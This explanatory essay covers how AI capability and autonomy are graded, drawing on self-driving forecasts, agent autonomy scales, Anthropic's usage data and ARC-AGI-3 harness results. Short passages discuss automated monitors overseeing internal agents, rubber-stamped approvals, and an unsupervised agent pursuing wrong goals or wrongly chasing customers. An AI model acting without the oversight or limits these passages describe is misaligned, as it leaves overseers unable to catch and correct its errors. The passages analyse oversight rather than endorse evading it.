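Even a forecast with a number and a date can be unclear. In February, Waymo (2026) wrote that it was "laying the groundwork" for rides in over 20 additional cities in 2026. It served six metropolitan areas at the time and 15 cities by October. Waymo may well have met that target if preparations count, but it was far short if passengers had to be riding in those cities. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) described the target as a plan to expand to those cities during the year.

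Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) gives a clearer target of a million rides a week by the end of December. With California at 357,000, the other states would have to supply about 643,000, although California has long been Waymo's largest market.

### Slower progress than engineers expected

Musk's forecasts are the clearest case of overestimating the technology. In October 2016 Tesla announced that every new car had the hardware it needed to drive itself. Tesla has since replaced the onboard computer several times, and Musk conceded in January 2025 that many older cars would need a new one. When Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin, an employee rode in the car as a safety monitor. The fleet did not pass a million miles without monitors until September 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

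Ford committed $1 billion in 2017 to Argo AI, a start-up that was to supply the software for Ford's Level 4 car. By May 2022, Argo had cars driving in Miami and Austin with no one at the wheel and employees as passengers. Ford and Volkswagen, its other main backer, closed Argo that October. The technology was late but did exist, and Ford had given up on making money from it soon. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said at the time that profitable autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off.

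That pessimistic forecast has been fairly accurate. Infobae reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unclear.

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise got further than Argo before it failed. It was carrying passengers in San Francisco by October 2023, when another vehicle hit a pedestrian and a Cruise car then struck her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. A forecast only of whether Cruise would reach Level 4 would have left out the most important question, whether it could keep its permits.

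Progress was slow partly because serious crashes are rare, so it takes an enormous amount of driving to show that a car is safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how much in 2016. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car were exactly as dangerous, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be

P = e^(−1.09n / 100,000,000)

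To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than human drivers, testers need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Waymo reached 270 million driverless miles in June 2026, a decade after that calculation.

Waymo could show results sooner by counting injuries, which are much more common than deaths. By its own analysis of five metropolitan areas, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles.

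### Level 3 worked in very few places

Honda met its date with 100 Legend saloons, available only on lease in Japan, which could take over in motorway traffic jams at up to 50 km/h. Mercedes-Benz followed with Drive Pilot, which in Germany initially worked at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic and later at up to 95, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. It was even more restricted in the United States, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Drivers there could use it only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and they paid $2,500 a year for it on top of the price of the hardware.

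A forecast that Mercedes would sell a Level 3 car by 2022 would have been correct. But drivers could read during their commute only on approved highways, in good weather and heavy traffic.

Mercedes left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the updated S-Class in 2026, and its technical chief, Jörg Burzer, admitted that the system had come too early. BMW's Level 3 system reached customers in 2024, according to *Nach Mercedes* (2026), and lasted about two years. BMW dropped it from the updated 7 Series because of weak demand but continued to develop the technology, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis, which owns Fiat and Peugeot, declared its Level 3 system ready in February 2025 but shelved it before selling any, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

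Cost and liability made the small operating area harder to accept. According to Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy*, developing a Level 3 system costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as Level 2, and responsibility for a crash may pass from the driver to the manufacturer. Mercedes now promotes a Level 2 system that handles junctions, traffic lights and city streets under the driver's supervision. Although its level is lower, it is probably more useful to most owners. Mercedes still plans a new Level 3 version that would work at up to 130 km/h, but has given no firm date.

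### Which level does a Tesla have?

Tesla sold an option called "Full Self-Driving" for years while its lawyers classed it as driver assistance. In late 2020, a few months after Musk said Level 5 was close, Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles in writing that the system was at Level 2. Anyone who judged Musk's forecast by the product's name could have called it correct. The option is now called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* points out that the driver must still watch the road and remains liable for a crash.

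Two forecasters watching the same Tesla taxi could also assign it different levels. In Texas and Florida, the taxis carry passengers with no employee inside, which makes them Level 4 if they also handle their own failures. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a safety monitor still rides along under California's permit rules. J3016 bases the level on what the car is designed to do, so the Bay Area cars are Level 4 prototypes if Tesla built them to manage without the monitor and Level 2 if it relies on the monitor to catch their mistakes.

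### The companies that skipped Level 3

Ford planned to skip Level 3, as IHS Automotive noted at the time, and its executive Raj Nair described a "full leap" to autonomy in The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*. Durbin (2016) compared this approach to Google's in *Ford Says It Will Have a Fully Autonomous Car by 2021*. Google had lent employees cars that drove themselves on motorways and found that they stopped paying attention, and one took a nap. Its engineers concluded that a person who has stopped watching can't reliably take over in a few seconds, so they worked on removing the driver.

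Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, five months before Honda leased its first Level 3 car. A forecaster waiting for Level 3 as a sign that Level 4 was near would have seen it only after Level 4 had arrived. But skipping Level 3 didn't guarantee success, since Ford also skipped it and ended up with no driverless product to sell.

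### What "Level 4 has arrived" meant in Las Vegas

In October 2026 Waymo's cars in Las Vegas began serving the airport. They drive with nobody at the wheel, so Level 4 has arrived there. However, the service area was only 24 square miles, so a visitor could ride from the airport to a hotel on the Strip but not to the Hoover Dam. Waymo was also still admitting riders gradually, so even a resident inside the area might not have had access.

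That same month Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles in five other areas within about a week, more than ten times its territory in Las Vegas. Its driving-automation level stayed the same, as it had since the Phoenix launch six years earlier. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, about one for every 23 Americans.

Permission to operate is also a poor measure of use. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses the state regulator's data for the third quarter of 2026. The area Waymo reported on grew from five counties to 18, but the company's rides fell by 3% from the previous quarter, partly because it had suspended motorway driving for over two months. September was still a record month, with about 1.53 million rides. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles that quarter without a passenger.

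Vehicle counts can also mislead, because a registered car may not be in service. On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 cars on Texas's register of automated vehicles and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). When Tesla announced in June that its driverless service covered the whole Austin area, it had about 50 cars there and some customers waited more than half an hour, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026).

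### Forecasts from people without cars to sell

Outsiders' forecasts could also be too pessimistic. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions that described services in words instead of level numbers. He expected a driverless taxi service in a major US city, with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points even within a restricted area, no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, about eight years before his date.

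Brooks has questioned how driverless such cars are when remote staff help them. Hubbard counts about four remote-assistance stops per 100 rides in California, so the help is occasional. Advice alone also doesn't lower a car's driving-automation level.

In 2022 two well-known programmers, John Carmack and Jeff Atwood, bet $10,000 on whether cars meeting Level 5 of J3016 would be commercially available for passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030, with Carmack betting that they would. Level 5 has no geographical limits, but the bet mentions only major cities. A service covering all of Los Angeles and Houston in any weather might seem to meet the city requirement, but it would be Level 4 if its cars could not also drive through rural Montana.

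In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in January 2024, people in the industry expected each level to arrive two or three years later, on average, than respondents had in 2021. They expected Level 4 taxis to be available at large scale by 2030. The forecast does not define "large scale", so it is unclear whether 15 cities in 2026 already counts.

### What carries over to AGI levels

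A forecast of "Expert AGI by 2029" leaves the same questions open as a forecast of Level 4 by 2021. The system might cost thousands of dollars per task, work only in English, or be available only to a few hundred people inside one company. A useful forecast would specify the cost, languages and availability, and name who will judge the result. When Tesla told California its system's level, both sides could rely on the definitions in J3016. AGI has no such shared standard, so disputes over its levels are likely to be worse.

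The slow spread from city to city is a much weaker guide. Waymo needs cars, depots, chargers and permits wherever it operates, and it has to test its software on local roads. A developer can release a new language model in most of the world on the same day, limited mainly by computing power and its own caution. The gap between the first system at a level and widespread use could be months for software, compared with six years so far for driverless taxis.

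Safety also held cars back in a way that it doesn't hold back most software. A lawyer can correct a bad clause in a draft contract before anyone signs it, but a passenger in a Cybercab has no brake pedal with which to stop the car. So AI can be worth paying for at error rates that would keep a car off the road, and the missed dates of 2021 are poor evidence that AI will also arrive later than forecast. They are better evidence about AI that acts without anyone checking it, such as a system that prescribes medicines. Developers of such systems face the problem that Kalra and Paddock quantified, which is that showing a system is safe enough takes longer when failures are rarer and more serious.

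## Should capability and autonomy be graded separately?

Whether a person checks an AI system's work depends on the product around the model as well as on the model. Suppose two firms use the same language model to chase unpaid invoices. At the first firm, a clerk opens a customer's file and clicks a button, and the model drafts a reminder that the clerk can edit, send or delete. At the second firm, the model runs all night with access to the accounts and the mail server. It finds late payments, decides which customers to chase, sends the reminders and offers some people a discount.

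The model has the same performance and generality at both firms. But if it misreads a date, the clerk at the first firm will probably notice, while the second firm will have accused a good customer of not paying. The firms have given it different levels of autonomy, meaning how much it may do without a person directing or approving it. J3016 similarly grades how driving is divided between a person and a machine.

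### Google DeepMind's six autonomy levels

Morris and colleagues list levels of autonomy in a separate table. For each one, they give the capability levels that "unlock" it, meaning that people could possibly, or would likely, adopt that way of working with AI successfully.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Possible with | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Not applicable | Not applicable |
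| 1: AI as a tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Checking grammar | Emerging Narrow AI | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: AI as a consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising a set of documents | Competent Narrow AI | Expert Narrow AI; Emerging AGI |
| 3: AI as a collaborator | A person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Emerging AGI | Expert Narrow AI; Competent AGI |
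| 4: AI as an expert | AI leads, while a person gives feedback or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Exceptional Narrow AI | Expert AGI |
| 5: AI as an agent | AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts alone | None listed | Exceptional AGI; superintelligence |

A narrow system usually needs a higher performance level than a general one to unlock the same autonomy level. Morris and colleagues argue that this is because general systems perform unevenly across tasks, so people can give them more autonomy on the tasks they do best.

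Designers and users may choose a lower level of autonomy than a system's capabilities allow, for safety or other reasons. Morris and colleagues give the example of a future in which fully self-driving cars are common. Learners, driving examiners and people who enjoy driving would still want cars without automation, and anyone might need one when extreme weather blinds the sensors. The risks also change as autonomy increases. People who use AI as a tool may lose their own skills, whereas a fully autonomous agent may pursue the wrong goals.

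The table does not completely separate capability from autonomy. A biologist gives AlphaFold a protein's sequence and gets back a predicted structure, which matches the table's description of a consultant. Yet protein folding appears two levels higher, as an example of AI leading the work, perhaps because AlphaFold is so good at it. Morris and colleagues also assume that a Level 5 agent behaves as people want without constant oversight and consults them when it should, which are abilities rather than permissions. A clumsy agent left running unsupervised therefore has no proper place in the table, although the second firm could set one up today.

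### From undersea vehicles to AI agents

Engineers were grading autonomy decades before anyone graded AGI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised ten levels in 1978 for remotely controlling undersea equipment. At the lowest level, a person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the operator agrees, and at the highest level it decides and acts alone. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied the idea separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under their model, the first invoicing firm could fully automate the search for late payments while leaving every decision about a customer to the clerk.

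Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argued in 2020 that a high degree of automation can coexist with a high degree of human control. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings. Morris and colleagues think their levels are compatible with this view because the levels describe styles of partnership. Still, any single scale from "human does everything" to "fully autonomous" suggests a trade-off between automation and control that good design can often avoid. The second firm could keep its night-time agent and gain much more control, with almost no loss of automation, by adding a cap on discounts, a list of customers the agent must not contact and a stop button.

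### Grading an agent by its user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) built a scale only for agents. (This Feng is not the lead author of *How Far Are We From AGI*.) They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they describe one agent working at five levels with the same model, the same tools and the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

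| Level | User's role | How the agent produces the report |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | They share out the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's advice and preferences |
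| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can only watch it or switch it off |

L3 and L4 differ in what the agent asks. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. A very capable agent can work at L1, and a much weaker one can work at L5 if its task is simple and well defined. Feng and colleagues therefore object to earlier schemes that, in their view, treat capability as useful mainly at the higher autonomy levels. This objection is a little unfair to Morris and colleagues, who also recommend lower autonomy levels for many purposes.

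The two scales are easy to confuse because they share some words. "Consultant" refers to the AI in Google DeepMind's table but to the user in this one. Collaboration is Level 3 in DeepMind's table and L2 in this one.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the user-role scale to 30 products, using public documents and demonstrations instead of experiments. Few products fit a single level. Ordinary chat was at L1, while a "deep research" mode in the same product could reach L3 to L5. Browser agents were mostly at L4 or L5. Business platforms were at L1 or L2 while employees designed an agent, but the finished agent often ran at L3 to L5, triggered by events such as a new email. An autonomy level, like a driving level, therefore applies to a feature in use, not to the whole product. Staufer and colleagues warn that people who use one chat window for everything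 may not realise when a request will trigger real actions.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to test an agent's level. The agent first attempts some tasks with no help, and it is at L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it doesn't, a person on standby gives approvals in the next round, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needed to reach that rate determines its level.

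This test measures something different from their definition. An agent might fail the first round because its developers made it wait for approval or because it is not good enough to work alone, and the resulting level would not show which. An incompetent agent that accepts no user input is at L5 by design, but it would fail the test for L5 and do no better in the later rounds.

### Does AGI have to be autonomous?

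Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade autonomy separately, from A.0 (none) to A.5 (full), on a scale adapted from the driving levels. They rate a Waymo car at A.4, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3, although Claude has the higher grade for generality. A scale that combined the two properties would misrepresent one of these systems. They consider A.5 a desirable goal only if developers can contain the system's effects, limit its capabilities and align it reliably with people's wishes.

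But they define autonomy as a *capacity* to act without external direction, whereas Feng and colleagues define it by how the agent is designed. Under the capacity definition, an agent doesn't become less autonomous just because its owner tells it to ask permission first.

This difference matters for definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems", while Morris and colleagues say that AGI and autonomy need not go together. A good argument for the charter's requirement is that much skilled work consists of deciding what to do next, noticing mistakes and keeping a project on course for weeks. A system that needed instructions every ten minutes could score well on thousands of short tasks and still be unable to replace a project manager.

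A definition of AGI should require the capacity to work without help, but not permission to do so. If it required permission, whether a system counted as AGI would depend on whether a company had switched on an approval screen. "Levels of AGI" proposes grading potential, not deployment, which leads to the same conclusion. A benchmark for AGI should include long projects without help, and a system that passes should count even if its owner never lets it work alone.

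OpenAI's third level, Agents, mixes capability and autonomy. Under its shorter definition, a developer could turn a Reasoner into an Agent by letting it take actions, without improving the model. Under either definition, a model that could run a week-long project but was available only as a chatbot might stay at Level 2.

More recent definitions have not settled the matter. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". "Independently" could mean either that the agent needs no help or that nobody has to approve its actions.

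### How much autonomy do people grant?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people used the company's Claude models. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the researchers timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it harder projects.

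Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It compares the turn lengths with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and an agent might finish five hours of human work in 40 minutes. The two figures therefore do not prove a gap, and Anthropic itself says they are not directly comparable. METR's tests also carry no real consequences, whereas a firm would have good reason to watch an agent closely if it failed half the time.

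Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* blurs this distinction when it says METR found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, "could work for" at least 16 hours. The 16 hours is again how long the tasks would take a person.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make similar claims about unused ability. They may be right, but all three companies would benefit if customers gave agents more work.

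The differences between new and experienced users are better evidence that autonomy depends on more than the model. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had largely switched from approving each step to watching and intervening, which gave the agent more freedom without giving up control. This arrangement doesn't fit well on Feng and colleagues' scale, because an L4 user approves actions and an L5 user can't redirect the agent at all.

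Agents can have more freedom on harder work than on easier work. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers had built, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. Checking every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and it tended to overcount human involvement, so the true shares are probably lower.

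A survey of large companies by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, found that people verified 69% of agents' decisions, according to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026).

The autonomy people grant can change quickly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" is the fourth of five steps above zero on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, and means that AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached the fifth step, full autonomy.

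The 26% could have come from better models, more trusting staff or both. The figure cannot separate these causes because Epoch's fourth step combines what the AI can complete with how closely people direct it. Grading the two separately could show how much each contributed.

### When separate grades help and when they hide something

Separate grades are most useful to people deciding how to deploy a model. A hospital might accept an Expert-level system that suggests diagnoses but reject the same system if it prescribed treatment on its own. A single score that rose with both capability and autonomy would make the prescribing version look better, even though only its autonomy had increased.

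Low autonomy can also give false reassurance, because raising it may take one click. Feng and colleagues imagine an L5 agent that earns money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so once its user approves. In a safety test without a user, only the L5 agent would earn money, but the risks of the two are almost the same. Anyone assessing what a model could do in the wrong hands should therefore consider the most autonomy that somebody could give it, not the setting its developer chose.

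A human role may also be mostly nominal. An L4 user who approves everything without reading it provides little more protection than an L5 observer, and Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem. According to Mint, software monitors at Anthropic checked every action by the roughly 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and people reviewed about 50 of the most serious cases a week. The term "human supervision" is accurate here but does not convey how few of the actions a person saw.

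It is best to grade capability and permission separately, and to count the ability to work for long periods without help as a capability. A developer might report that a model completes 80% of two-day accounting projects unaided, but that the product built on it asks for approval before every payment. If the developer later removed the approval step, customers could see that the product had become more autonomous but the model had not become better at accounting.

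## Can a system with uneven abilities be given a single level?

Suppose testers compare an AI system with skilled adults on ten abilities. It scores at the 99th percentile on two, and at the 97th, 95th, 92nd, 88th, 75th, 60th, 45th and 20th on the others. Its level on Google DeepMind's scale depends on how the testers combine these scores.

| Rule | Combined score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lowest score | 20 | Emerging |
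| Take the mean | 77 | Competent |
| Take the score it reaches on at least 80% of abilities | 60 | Competent |
| Take the median | 90 | Expert |

### What each rule assumes

Using the lowest score as the overall grade makes sense if every ability is essential. A pilot who flies superbly but can't understand the radio should not be flying. But one bad score then outweighs nine good ones, even if it comes from a badly designed test. Adding abilities to the list can only lower the grade or leave it unchanged, so testers who cover more abilities will tend to give lower grades.

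The mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses. It also treats every ten-percentile gap as equal, although percentiles only rank people. If human scores follow a bell curve, moving from the 89th percentile to the 99th takes more than four times as much improvement as moving from the 50th to the 60th. Converting the ten scores to standard deviations before averaging them would put the system at about the 86th percentile instead of the 77th. It would still be Competent, but a slightly stronger system could be Expert when standard deviations are averaged and Competent when percentiles are.

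The median doesn't reflect how bad the weakest abilities are, so the system would still be Expert if its lowest score fell from 20 to zero. The 80% rule similarly allows two failures, however serious, and the 80% figure is arbitrary. The system would be Emerging if the pass mark were 90% and Expert if it were 50%. Google DeepMind's levels paper doesn't specify the pass mark, so this system could be either Emerging or Competent under its rule.

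Every rule except the lowest score also depends on how testers divide up the abilities. If they split the weakest ability into three and the system scored 20 on each part, its rating would drop to Emerging under the 80% rule and to Competent under the median, even though the system itself had not changed.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, gives a system a single score by averaging its results in ten domains. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human abilities, and each counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Equal weights prevent vast knowledge from dominating the result, but a system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory would still score 90%. That sounds close to AGI, but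 the system could not do most office jobs if it forgot every client overnight.

### A number for unevenness

In their January 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues propose measuring unevenness separately. They first express a system's result on each task as a distance from the human average:

z_i = max(−C, min(C, (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i))

Here x_i is the system's score on task i, μ_i is the average human score, and σ_i is the standard deviation of human scores. C limits extreme scores so that a single superhuman skill can't dominate the overall result. With C = 3, the example value Morris and colleagues use, a system that scores ten standard deviations above the human average counts as only three above. They admit that any limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th human percentile (2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations above the average).

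The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these z-scores across N tasks:

J = √((1/N) · Σ_i (z_i − z̄)²)

Here z̄ is the system's average z-score, and J runs from 0 to C. A system gets 0 if it is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task. The paper's worked example uses two Google models and two tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

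| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. It fell because visual reasoning, the weaker ability, improved by about 1.5 standard deviations while mathematics improved by only 0.3. Morris and colleagues stress that two tasks only illustrate the method and that they do not endorse these benchmarks. They leave measuring real models to later research.

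The example also uses inconsistent baselines, comparing the models with experts on mathematics but with people in general on the visual puzzles. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in that subject, and Gemini 3 Pro's index would be about 1.27 instead of 0.91.

The limit can also hide unevenness. A system that is three standard deviations above people at one task and twenty above them at another gets an index of 0. J also doesn't show where a system is weak. The system with ten abilities has a J of about 1.0, assuming bell curves, and so would a system with the same ten scores for different abilities. One might be excellent at mathematics with a poor memory and the other the reverse, a difference that would matter to an employer.

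### The level as a floor

Morris and colleagues relate jaggedness to AGI milestones by describing a level of AGI as a floor of general capability, with a system's special strengths as spikes above it. They sometimes describe this as a floor across all skills, which is stricter than the levels paper's standard of "most tasks". The system with ten abilities is Competent on most of them, but its floor across all ten is Emerging.

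They think a system whose weakest ability is only Emerging is unlikely to have large effects on society, even if it excels at mathematics, because it probably needs some minimum of memory or planning to be useful. If its weakest ability is Competent, a few much stronger ones might be enough for it to replace workers in some sectors, well before it counts as Expert AGI. They also hypothesize that very uneven systems will tend to complement workers, who can fill the gaps, while more even systems might suddenly replace workers once the price is low enough.

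This is a sensible way to combine a level with a profile, but the floor may matter less than Morris and colleagues think. AlphaFold has no general abilities, yet it has already changed how biologists work. Elsewhere in the paper, they themselves say that highly jagged systems might transform society long before any system has an AGI-level floor across all skills.

They expect unevenness to last, although they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked.

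### From levels to profiles

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues went further and proposed a method of assessment that produces no level. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. Problem solving and social cognition each draw on several of these. The assessment has three steps:

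1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school.
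3. Work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, and present the ten percentiles as a profile.

A profile only partly avoids the choice between a mean and a median. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. This still judges the system by its lowest score, though it doesn't assign a level. Uneven scores also have to be combined within each faculty. Memory, for example, includes both knowing facts and remembering events, and a chatbot might know the date of every battle in the Napoleonic Wars but remember nothing about yesterday's conversation. Someone has to decide how to combine those results into one percentile for memory.

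The percentiles don't translate directly into Google DeepMind's levels either, because the sample includes adults who finished school whether or not they have the relevant skill.

The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for several faculties and that many existing tests are public. To fill the gaps, they announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and the results were due on 1 June. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a full profile of any real model since.

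Google DeepMind published a test of reliability on 24 November. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get every variant in a family right consistently. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the main ones include miscounted objects and misjudged positions (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

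Much of the drop would occur even if errors were random. A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). The concentration of errors in vision is better evidence of a real gap. But the result shows that a level depends on what "can do" means. A model that passes when one correct answer is enough may fail when it has to be right every time. A fair comparison would hold people to the same standard.

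### One model, two scores

A model's rating can also change with the harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026 the foundation behind it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results, among others:

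| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that they fit. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run.

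TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. It also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including TNW, had repeated between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

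Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. The adapter is closer to what a customer can buy and arguably closer to how people play, since a person doesn't lose their train of thought after every move.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may not be separable. They acknowledge that this makes a model seem to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. To correct for this, they suggest giving the people in the comparison the same tools. ARC Prize did not give its human players a scratch pad or a code interpreter, so it treats Astra's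 results in a third harness, where the model could write and run its own programs, as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Anyone who assigns a level should therefore name the harness. Astra might be rated at one level as a bare model and at a higher one as a product, and both ratings could be correct.

### Where does a late-2026 model belong?

GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model. On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on a benchmark covering eleven fields, such as law and chip design, but called it bad at software engineering. The older model is still easier to place on Google DeepMind's scale because ARC Prize compared it with people in detail.

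Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill. For each level of each game, it recorded the median number of actions among the people who finished. This baseline is somewhat demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up. Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described the result on OpenAI's launch page as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

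This is good evidence that Astra is at least Competent at working out unfamiliar games with that harness, but not that it is Expert, because ARC Prize compared it with the median player, not the 90th percentile. ARC Prize also notes that these games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real situations, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

For other abilities, the human comparison is weaker or missing. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI reported that Astra solved 98% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. Astra is very probably Expert or better at problems of this kind, but the score doesn't measure what share of mathematicians it outperformed, so its exact level is a guess.

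Live Science also describes tests by the company Artificial Analysis, in which Astra ranked lower than GPT-5.6 Sol had on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Astra did worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents too. A new model can therefore lose ground on some abilities while gaining on others. These results can't be used to assign Astra a level, however, because they compare models only with each other, not with skilled workers.

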